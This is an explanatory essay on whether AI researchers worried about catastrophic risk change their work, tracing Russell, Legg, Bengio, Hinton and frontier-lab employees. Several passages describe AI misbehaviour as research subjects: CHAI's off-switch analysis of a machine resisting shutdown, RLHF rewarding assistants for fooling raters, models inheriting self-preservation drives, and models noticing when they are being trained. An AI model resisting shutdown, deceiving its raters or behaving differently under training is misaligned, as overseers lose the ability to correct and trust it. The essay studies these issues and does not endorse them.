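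Arkose also sent people a form six months after their call. Of the first 12 to reply, five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Those three are the best evidence from any of these programmes that a conversation can change what an established researcher works on. But Arkose didn't say how many people it had sent the form to, and people with good news have more reason to fill it in. It acknowledged in the same application that changing direction mid-career is hard, and that one call might not be enough.

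Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise money. The closure is little evidence either way about whether the calls worked, because funders gave Arkose hardly any feedback. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes and publications, Arkose replied that privacy made individual successes hard to share, and posted a chart of answers to the six-month form.

By then Gates had moved to FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that runs workshops for researchers. Its latest Alignment Workshop, held alongside ICML in July 2026, drew nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety groups, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). FAR.AI's *Events* page includes praise from past attendees, among them Anca Dragan, who didn't need to switch to safety work because she directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The page has no figure for how many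 other attendees switched.

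## Ten researchers named in 2015, and their work since

Five months is too short to see a research agenda change, so this section follows ten researchers over eleven years, which should be long enough. Scott Alexander named them in May 2015, in a list of twelve AI researchers who took superintelligence seriously, written in reply to Ramez Naam's four sceptics. The other two, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, were long dead. Alexander chose the ten without knowing what they would do next, whereas someone making the list today would be more likely to remember researchers who had switched to safety than those who hadn't.

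Alexander explained in Slate Star Codex that he wanted full professors with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists at big companies. They had to work on AI and ML and to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Because of the "and/or", people who expected machines to overtake us but weren't worried about it also qualified. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, for their suggestions, so the list probably favours researchers whom the AI-risk community already knew.

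| Researcher | View by 2015 | Main work since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Badly aligned AI could end the species | How machines can learn what people want | New safety agenda, under way by early 2015 |
| Steve Omohundro | Advanced AI will develop dangerous drives by default | Provably safe AI | Safety agenda, begun well before 2015 |
| Shane Legg | AI is the century's biggest risk | Building AGI | Some safety work |
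| Marcus Hutter | A singularity could make individual lives worth less | Theory of ideal intelligent agents | Some safety work |
| David McAllester | Self-improving machines would be "incredibly dangerous" | Theory of deep learning | No visible change |
| Murray Shanahan | Superintelligence is both a threat and an opportunity | Language models and the nature of minds | No visible change |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | Neural networks | No visible change |
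| Andrew Davison | "Not in the super-optimistic camp" | Robot vision | No visible change |
| Hans Moravec | Robots will replace us, as our heirs | Vision systems for industrial robots | Not worried to begin with |
| Richard Sutton | AI will escape our control, and we should prepare | Reinforcement learning | Not worried to begin with |

The results for Russell and Legg are the most reliable. Most of the others are based on each researcher's best-known work, so finding a couple of obscure safety papers could change someone's classification from "no visible change" to "some safety work".

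### Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell had some of these worries for about twenty years before they changed his research. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", but he spent those years on general problems in AI. He recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he noticed in the 1980s that a perfectly rational machine would have to plan over the whole future of the universe, which no computer can do. He set out to learn how real decision-makers manage. The University of Bremen's *Publications of Stuart J. Russell* includes a 1998 paper on reinforcement learning and a 2000 paper on inference about systems that change over time.

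By March 2015 he was working on how a machine could acquire an approximation of human values, and he proposed inverse reinforcement learning as the method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score and looks for behaviour that raises it. In the inverse method, the system observes behaviour and infers what score it seems to be raising. A household robot that sees its owner get up every morning, grind some beans and then look happy should conclude that the owner values coffee.

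Russell could build on his own earlier work, because he had helped develop this method in a 2000 paper with Andrew Ng. By 2015 Ng was comparing worries about evil AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars, so researchers with the same technical background could hold opposite views of the risk.

Quanta Magazine attributed the new urgency of Russell's concerns to rapid progress in AI. If that is right, he passes the test for people who carry on because AGI is far away, since his work changed when AGI began to look closer. He also started before the large funding arrived. In August 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under his leadership. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes him as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream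 academic it knew of. This suggests that the other professors on Alexander's list had not made a similar move by then, though a funder has reason to praise the person it is funding.

Much of CHAI's research concerns assistance games. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Both try to maximise

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

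Here sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the person's and the machine's actions, γ makes later rewards count for less, and θ is the person's goal. The machine never sees θ and has to infer it from the person's actions.

CHAI (2020) reported that a machine that solves an assistance game lets people switch it off, a result about the self-preservation problem that Vael Gates later put to 97 researchers. In an invented example, a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of helping its owner by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits for its owner to decide, the owner will allow the action when it helps and switch the machine off when it doesn't, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average. The machine therefore does best by letting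 its owner switch it off. This incentive vanishes if the machine is certain that the action will help, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

The basic game includes only one person. CHAI (2022) acknowledged that this treats humanity as a single unit, and that deciding on behalf of many people raises questions philosophers have debated for millennia.

The games were also hard to use outside toy problems. Earlier versions had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated player finished 71% of a house in 200 building actions alone, and 80% in 158 with the assistant. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Real players also needed fewer actions with the new assistant,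 and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope the method will replace RLHF, partly because RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling the people who rate it. But Russell changed the field's agenda much less than his own. Nine years after CHAI's launch, Laidlaw's team still described assistance games as poorly studied, and RLHF and its variants were the standard way to train AI assistants.

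Even Russell's own agenda is mixed. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) listed a year of his publications, including ten separate technical papers. Three are clearly about safety, including one that showed how to beat superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that wouldn't fool a person. At least four are general ML, including two on learning from a fixed set of past data. Neurotree's *Stuart J. Russell* also lists a 2020 paper on a tool for analysing seismic and acoustic signals. His papers alone suggest a partial change of agenda, but the centre, his 2019 book on controlling AI and his many meetings with governments make the change look much more complete.

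His students' careers are also mixed. Of the four who finished PhDs at CHAI that year, one went to FAR.AI, the safety organisation that Gates later joined. Another joined DeepMind, one took a postdoc at Berkeley and one became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

Russell was still revising his position in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it led people to think that the solution was a machine that knew exactly what we want, which he considered unattainable. This view fits his research, in which the machine is safe because it is uncertain about the goal.

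### Legg at DeepMind

Shane Legg is much closer to the kind of researcher critics have in mind. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He then co-founded DeepMind to build AGI. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of it causing human extinction within a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate.

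In the same interview he said he wouldn't wait for a solution to the safety problem before working on AGI. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. He still thought some theoretical questions were worth studying. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his co-founders made Google agree to set up an AI ethics board.

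In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) defended a stronger version of this view. He argued that a safe AGI must understand the world and reason at least as well as a person, and that it needs a clear specification of the values it should follow. Understanding and reasoning are capabilities, so he concluded that "there's no separating capabilities from safety". He invited the audience to tell him why this was a terrible idea, and to apply for jobs on DeepMind's new safety team.

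The argument shows that a safe AGI must be capable, but it doesn't follow that making a system more capable makes it safer. A system that understands ethics perfectly might still not act on it. Legg thought that specifying fairly normal human values wouldn't be too hard, but CHAI's *Research* says that a first attempt to write human values down mathematically will inevitably contain serious mistakes. So two of the most safety-minded people on Alexander's list disagree about which part of the problem is hard, and each has a research agenda that fits his view.

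Since then, Legg has worked on safety mostly as an executive. Google DeepMind (2024) named him as executive sponsor of its AGI safety team, which had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size. In a discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. Legg also leads the company's AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025) and co-wrote its main technical report on AGI safety with 29 others. Sponsoring a team may do more good than writing papers, but we can't tell from the team's growth how much of it he caused.

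The team's agenda has moved closer to the company's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team used to avoid the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams to get safety methods into released models, since it expects those models to resemble the ones that will speed up AI research. This is the change one would expect from Legg's 2011 answer that safety researchers should study a concrete system once there is one.

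He continues to pursue AGI. In September 2026 he still put the chance of a "minimal" AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He said capabilities must not get ahead of safety, and that it was worth considering a proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow the release of frontier models. This is some support for a slowdown that would affect his own company, but it commits him to very little.

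### The other eight

Steve Omohundro had already changed fields before 2015. He had been a computer science professor working on machine vision and lip-reading robots. He then argued in a paper on "basic AI drives" that advanced systems with very different goals would develop the same dangerous tendencies, an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis. By the time Alexander listed him, he was running a think tank on beneficial AI. In 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that we should trust powerful AI only with mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements.

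Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's thesis, has done safety research on the side. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper, included in CHAI's publication list, on whether a rational agent would rewrite its own goals. He and his co-authors found that the agent has no reason to do so as long as it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current goals. In 2018 he co-wrote a review of AGI safety research. His main subject is still the mathematics of an ideally intelligent agent, on which he co-wrote a textbook in 2024.

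In 2009, David McAllester chaired the AAAI subgroup that wanted to reassure the public. He thought it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly, but he expected the first AGI systems to be safe and to provide a good test bed, leaving time to think about the dangerous ones later. Someone who believes that has little reason to drop his research, and McAllester continued to work on ML theory, including a 2023 paper on the mathematics behind image generators.

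Andrew Davison wrote that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, and that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 to 30 years. He has continued to develop systems that let a robot map its surroundings and locate itself within them. Like the X-ray researcher, he can say that his work doesn't bring superintelligence much closer. But robots that understand their surroundings would give a superintelligence more ways to act.

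Murray Shanahan is the hardest to classify. He joined DeepMind in 2017 and writes mostly about language models and what kind of minds, if any, they have. His 2023 paper *Role Play with Large Language Models* warns that a chatbot only playing someone fighting for survival could do as much harm as someone actually fighting for it. That could count as safety work. Jürgen Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable in 2015, but thought that competition between AIs with different goals would decide which survived. He kept working on neural networks, and by 2023 he was telling journalists that people shouldn't fear AI.

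Moravec and Sutton are examples of researchers included because of the "and/or". Moravec predicted that machines would surpass us by 2050, and welcomed them as our evolutionary heirs. Sutton said that AIs "will not be under our control", which is the view that defines AI-risk concern. But he also warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries", so he saw the attempt at control as part of the danger. His continued work on reinforcement learning was consistent with that view. In 2021 he co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, which argues that maximising reward could be enough to produce general intelligence.

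### How little the concern asked of them

Alexander ended his essay by saying there was little controversy, since both sides wanted a few bright people to make a start and neither wanted a ban. Even Yann LeCun, whom he considered the most vocal sceptic, said that people should think about the risk and design precautions, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering was widespread. Eric Horvitz thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified spending time and effort on them. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summed up the agreement as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

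Alexander did see a serious disagreement about urgency. Some researchers thought the field could deal with the problem when it arose. Others feared that AI might at some point improve so quickly that only work done beforehand would help. He suspected that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject hadn't understood this possibility.

By the standard of Alexander's essay, a few bright people were enough, so most of the ten could carry on as before without hypocrisy. In 2015 a few people made a large difference. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each spent about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). CHAI's launch grant came to $1.1 million a year, so Russell's change of direction created a group about as big as either of them. By the essay's standard, the ten had then done their share.

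That standard suited people who thought there was plenty of time, but it is a weaker defence for anyone on the list who now expects superintelligence within a few years and still leaves the problem to others.

### Small numbers and famous names

Eight of the ten, all but Moravec and Sutton, were at least somewhat worried. Two of the eight made safety their main subject, so some worried researchers do change what they work on. Both, however, had begun working on safety before Alexander published his list. Two of the other six did some safety work afterward, but neither made it their main subject.

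This seems to count against the idea that concern eventually changes research agendas, but six people is a very small sample. Even if 39% of such researchers eventually switched, a random group of six would include no switchers about one time in twenty. These six also aren't a random sample of any larger group.

Choosing people for their prestige could bias the result in either direction. Five of the six were professors, so fear of losing a job is a poor explanation for why they kept working on the same things. But they became famous through decades of work in one specialty, and would give up more by leaving it than a doctoral student would. A famous researcher can also help in ways that a student can't, as Legg did by sponsoring a team. The list is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of younger researchers who do most of the field's work.

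The list of ten also has no comparison group, and people outside it moved towards safety too. Bart Selman, who co-wrote the sceptical AAAI report of 2009, was one of CHAI's original investigators and collaborators. Michael Littman told Jeff Kaufman in 2017 that nobody could yet do productive work on superintelligence risk. CHAI's publication list includes a 2021 paper he co-wrote on which tasks a reward can express.

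## Hinton, Bengio and the signatories of 2023

In 2023 thousands of people signed one or both of two public statements about AI. The signatures are dated, so readers can compare what a researcher worked on before and after signing. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known professor to sign both, changed his research agenda soon afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton left his job and started warning the public, but he mostly stopped doing research rather than changing topic.

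### What they signed

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the first statement, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the heads of some AI companies. The letter's page now gives a total of 31,810.

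Most professors could sign the letter without giving up any of their work, because hardly any university could afford to train a model larger than GPT-4, and the institute said it wasn't asking for a pause on AI development in general. The only sentence with much bearing on research agendas called for AI research to be "refocused" on making the most powerful existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and aligned, among other things. A professor could sign and change nothing without ignoring that sentence, because "more accurate" already describes the aim of much ordinary ML research.

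The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the second statement, a one-sentence warning about extinction, on 30 May. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The centre said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Of the first 50 names on the *Statement on AI Risk*, 31 have the label "AI Scientists", although one is the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

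Neither statement committed its signatories to any particular research. The May statement is much better evidence of concern about AI risk, because extinction is the only AI danger it mentions. The March letter also covered propaganda and lost jobs, so people could sign it without fearing extinction.

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the March letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of the six-month pause it called for. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. The interviewees had signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. All of them thought AI was moving too fast, but most did not expect the apocalyptic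 scenario that parts of the letter describe.

These 37 people are a poor sample of ML researchers. Only 26% of those contacted took part, and they included a philosopher, several executives and a professor in a psychiatry department. But their answers still show that the 31,810 signatures aren't a count of people who fear extinction. A signatory who worried about misinformation and kept working on computer vision hasn't contradicted a belief about extinction, because they may never have held one.

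Struckman and Kupiec finished within about two months of the letter's publication, so they couldn't have found out what signatories worked on later.

### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Before 2023 his main goal was to give neural networks "system 2" abilities, or slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition. He had started on this almost a decade earlier with work on attention, a method that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input and that later became the basis of large language models. In 2020 he and Anirudh Goyal wrote a long paper on what deep learning would need to match higher-level human thinking. He also worked on drug discovery, climate change and guidelines for the responsible use of AI.

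In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled in 2023 that he had read Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument for AI risk "intellectually" and was glad that some people studied safety, but he went on with his own research. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away.

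When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 reasoned better still, apparently without any fundamentally new idea behind it. Bengio had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might supply the reasoning such models lacked. If he was right, his own research could help close the remaining gap to human-level AI. He changed his estimate for reaching that level to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the March 2023 letter.

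One reason worried researchers give for carrying on with their work is that AGI is far away, and Bengio's case is close to a clean test of it. He heard Russell's argument in 2019 but kept his agenda while he thought AGI was far away, changing it only when he came to think AGI was near.

Bengio later gave a less flattering account in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained. He wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved. On this account, his belief that AGI was far away was partly an excuse, and a critic in 2020 who concluded from his papers that he didn't really believe Russell's warning would have been more or less right.

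But Bengio looked for reasons to dismiss ChatGPT, found examples of incoherent answers, and changed his mind anyway, which he would not have done if his earlier view had been only an excuse. Both accounts are his own recollections, and the second is part of an appeal to other people to change course, which gives him a reason to portray his earlier self as blind. The 2023 account is closer to the events, and even there he admitted to "somehow looking the other way".

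Bengio changed his work gradually, and anyone who checked his publications at the end of 2023 would have missed most of the change. In November 2023 the British government asked him to lead what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The first full edition appeared in 2025. The report involved a lot of work on AI risk, but it summarised other people's research. According to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio began the research that led to his nonprofit, LawZero, in spring 2024, about a year after he signed the letter. LawZero launched in June 2025, and its main technical paper followed in summer 2026.

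### What LawZero is trying to build

LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world but has no goals in it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of current systems to two stages of training, either of which can produce goals that no designer chose. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Further training, such as RLHF, then rewards them for how their answers affect the people who rate them.

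Their alternative has three parts.

Before training, software rewrites ordinary sources as records of who claimed what. A website's statement that the earth is flat becomes a record that someone claimed this, and the system must infer whether the claim is true. It should therefore treat a person's stated wish to survive as a fact to explain about that person rather than as an example to copy.

**Training a predictor.** The predictor, *Q*, receives a question *y* and a context *x*, and estimates the probability that a perfectly rational reasoner would assign after seeing all the data:

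Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

The system can answer immediately, or first generate possible explanations and average over them. Its training never depends on what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. If it predicts a bank run and the prediction causes one, it gets no reward for being right.

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system withholds the answer and 3% if it releases it. Releasing the answer roughly triples the odds, so a guardrail set to block any answer that at least doubles them would block this one. LawZero plans to apply the same check first to the actions of other companies' AI agents.

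Training might still happen to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the possible predictors at the start of training are grouped by how well they fit the training target, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one would be no more than one in a million.

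The proof is short, and its result depends on *C* and *R* being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and few patterns of error do that. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. These arguments are reasonable, but the theorem assumes the limit on *C* without proving it.

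The paper acknowledges other gaps. It lists requirements for the data-sorting software but gives no algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and somebody could still build the predictor into an agent with goals. Someone also has to specify the harm, which the paper calls a very difficult question.

By November 2026, LawZero listed three more papers on its research page. One sets out the risks of AI agents, and another is a non-technical overview of the Scientist AI. The third reports experiments on existing language models, which could often tell with perfect accuracy which sentence researchers had interfered with inside the network. That matters for safety because a model might use the same ability to notice that it is being trained. None of this work tests a complete Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according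 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

A sceptic might suspect that Bengio has only relabelled his old research, as the PhD student in Tübingen saw academics do. Much of his safety work does continue his earlier research. The paper describes the predictor's quick answers as system 1 and its use of explanations as system 2, so the deliberate reasoning he had wanted to add to neural networks is now part of a safety proposal. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, also lists one of his safety projects, on sampling explanations from language models.

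But relabelling wouldn't require him to give anything up, whereas consequence invariance rules out rewarding the predictor for what its outputs achieve in the world. Companies train many of their most capable agents with such rewards. Russell likewise built his safety research on a method he had helped develop years earlier. Researchers who switch can evidently keep many of their old tools, so switching may be easier than starting again.

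### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton didn't sign the March letter. He told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job. He left Google that spring, after about a decade there. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) noted that his name was at the top of the May statement. When some readers assumed he had left to attack Google, he replied on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

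Hinton's worry grew partly out of his own research. He had been looking for ways to make computers learn more as brains do, using much less power, and came to suspect that digital computers already had the better method. Bengio summarised the argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. Digital models can share what they have learned very quickly, while people talking to each other transmit only about 39 bits per second. On this argument, a machine that used just the same principles as human intelligence would still end up far ahead of us.

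Hinton quit his job, as critics say worried researchers would. He left so that he could speak freely, and has since spent much of his time warning about AI. But his departure is weak evidence that worry changes what researchers work on. He was 75 when he left, and told an interviewer that he was getting too old for technical work that involved remembering a lot of details. He would probably have done less research in the following years even if he had thought AI was safe.

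LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same chatbots and remained sceptical of the risk. The three had similar expertise and prestige, but Bengio changed his research agenda and Hinton left his job. LeCun did neither, which is consistent with his never having been worried.

### Professors who switched, and professors who didn't

Four other signatories show how varied the results are, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what share of signatories changed course.

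| Signatory | Statement | Main work before 2023 | Work since | Did the agenda change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Both | Deliberate reasoning in neural networks | Scientist AI | Yes, after signing |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May | Neural networks | Public warnings | Research mostly stopped |
| Roger Grosse | May | Training neural networks efficiently | Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data | Yes, beginning before he signed |
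| Anca Dragan | May | Robots that infer what people want | Directing safety at Google DeepMind | Only in part; her topic was already close |
| David Silver | May | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | No |
| Phillip Isola | March | Computer vision | Computer vision and how networks represent the world | No |

Grosse, a professor at Toronto, was known for a method that speeds up training by approximating how a network's error responds to changes in its settings. In August 2023 he and colleagues at Anthropic used a later version of that method to estimate which training examples had most influenced a language model's answers. They presented this as a way to understand and reduce the risks of such models. He was using his existing tools for a new purpose, much as Bengio and Russell did. But signing the May statement can't have caused the change, because the paper came out only about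 ten weeks later and work of that size takes longer.

Dragan was an associate professor at Berkeley when she signed, and had worked with Russell on how machines can learn human goals. Her move to Google DeepMind gave her a much larger safety team, but she was already working on the problem. Both Dragan and Grosse were interested in safety before they signed. A study that counted them as people redirected by concern would be right that they were concerned, but could easily misdate when that concern began.

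Silver, who worked at Google DeepMind and was also a professor at University College London, led the team that built the Go program AlphaGo. In 2025 he and Richard Sutton argued in an essay that the next great advances would come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. In a brief discussion of safety, they said such agents would bring both new risks and some advantages. Critics have in mind cases like this one, where someone who had signed a warning about extinction does capabilities research. He may think that this approach is safer or that the benefits justify it, but we can't tell which from his signature.

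Isola, at MIT, is easier to defend, because a professor with his opinions can sign the March letter and go on doing research without contradicting himself. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he blamed competition for the reckless pace of AI, that he would be more comfortable if development were happening only in a research context, and that his lifelong motivation had been to understand intelligence scientifically. In 2024 he and his colleagues argued that different neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, which is a scientific claim with no obvious effect on the danger.

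Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning who signed the May statement and also spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, similarly wanted strong regulation of industry but thought it "should not inhibit research". He also thought the field should work more on explaining what AI systems do. He was already retired, so his publications since then are weak evidence of whether he meant this.

### Who can afford to switch

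Bengio was probably in a better position to change topic than anyone else in the field. He had a permanent post, more citations than any other computer scientist, and an institute, Mila, that could house a new organisation. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and by September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had provided another C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A doctoral student who makes the same decision might lose a supervisor and, if the first safety project fails, may have no publications to show a future employer. A failed project would do much less harm to Bengio's career.

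A student's failure to switch is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than a senior researcher's. But the objection doesn't excuse senior researchers. Silver could have switched with little fear of unemployment, and he continued with reinforcement learning, so job security alone doesn't make researchers want to switch.

Senior researchers can more easily act on a concern about AI risk than students can, but they may find it harder to accept the concern in the first place. Bengio, who had been in research since 1986, wrote that it was hard to question the value of his work because he had built his career and identity around it. He told TIME that it was like learning that you have been building a bomb when you thought you had been doing good. A second-year student who concludes that a thesis topic is dangerous has to give up only a year or so of work, without having to reconsider a whole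 life.

When senior researchers do move, they make it easier for junior ones to follow. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate from early 2023 that only about 80 to 120 people worldwide were working full-time on alignment, so a student who wanted such a job had very few places to apply. LawZero reported in *LawZero to Attend ICML 2026 in Seoul*, in the summer of 2026, that it had a research team of about 25 and hoped to have roughly 70 by the end of the year. It was hiring ML scientists, developers, evaluation experts and mathematicians. If it reaches that target, Bengio's change of course will have created more than half as many research jobs as the whole field of alignment had when he signed the 2023 letter.

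A worried student can no longer say that there is nowhere to go, at least if they are good enough to be hired.

In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio asked former students and others who had built on his work to leave the frontier companies if they truly put safety first. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He had taken about four years to change course after reading Russell's book, so he was asking them to act faster than he had. They could apply to work at his institute, though few of them could raise C$300 million to start their own.

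## Researchers inside the frontier companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about a month before Bengio asked people to leave the frontier companies. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Improving pretraining is capabilities research by any definition.

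Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He named none of them, so this is hearsay, but thousands of colleagues could have contradicted it, and those who replied in public mostly confirmed it.

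### Leaving

Coxon told Axios that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Someone mainly after money would have waited, although a determined sceptic can argue that talk of world-ending power raises the value of the OpenAI equity he still owns.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. He left because of that expectation. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pushing ahead.

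Coxon's case shows that worried capabilities researchers don't always carry on. It is a less useful example of a changed research agenda, because he left the industry altogether instead of moving to safety work. It's also unclear how long he had been worried. If he joined OpenAI in 2023 already believing what he wrote in 2026, he did three years of the work that critics object to before he stopped.

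Most of the other well-known people who left over safety were safety researchers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). These departures are good evidence of sincerity, but they don't slow capabilities research. They may make it more dangerous, because if nobody takes over the job, the company trains the same models with one fewer person looking for problems.

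### Speaking up

Over the next few days, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI backed Coxon under their own names. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected many of the posts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" or something close to it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is sometimes grouped with them, spoke separately in a video made for the safety nonprofit Palisade Research and released three weeks later. He put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

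| Person | Job | Capabilities or safety? | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Capabilities | Yes, he left the industry |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Safety | No |
| Samuel Marks and Joe Benton | Safety researchers, Anthropic | Safety | No |
| Anna Wang and Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | Unclear from their titles | No change announced |
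| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unclear from his title | No change announced |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind, until June | Safety | He had already left the company |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Safety | No |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment engineer, OpenAI | Safety | No |
| Paul Christiano | Safety researcher, lately in government | Safety | He moved into oversight, on OpenAI's nonprofit board |

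Coxon is the only person in the table who clearly worked on capabilities. Most of the others were already doing the work you might expect a worried researcher to switch to, so continuing it doesn't count against them. Zeteo asked whether "something more important" had been taking up Hubinger's time at work, since he had admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. That is a fair question about his results, but it isn't evidence that he doesn't believe what he says.

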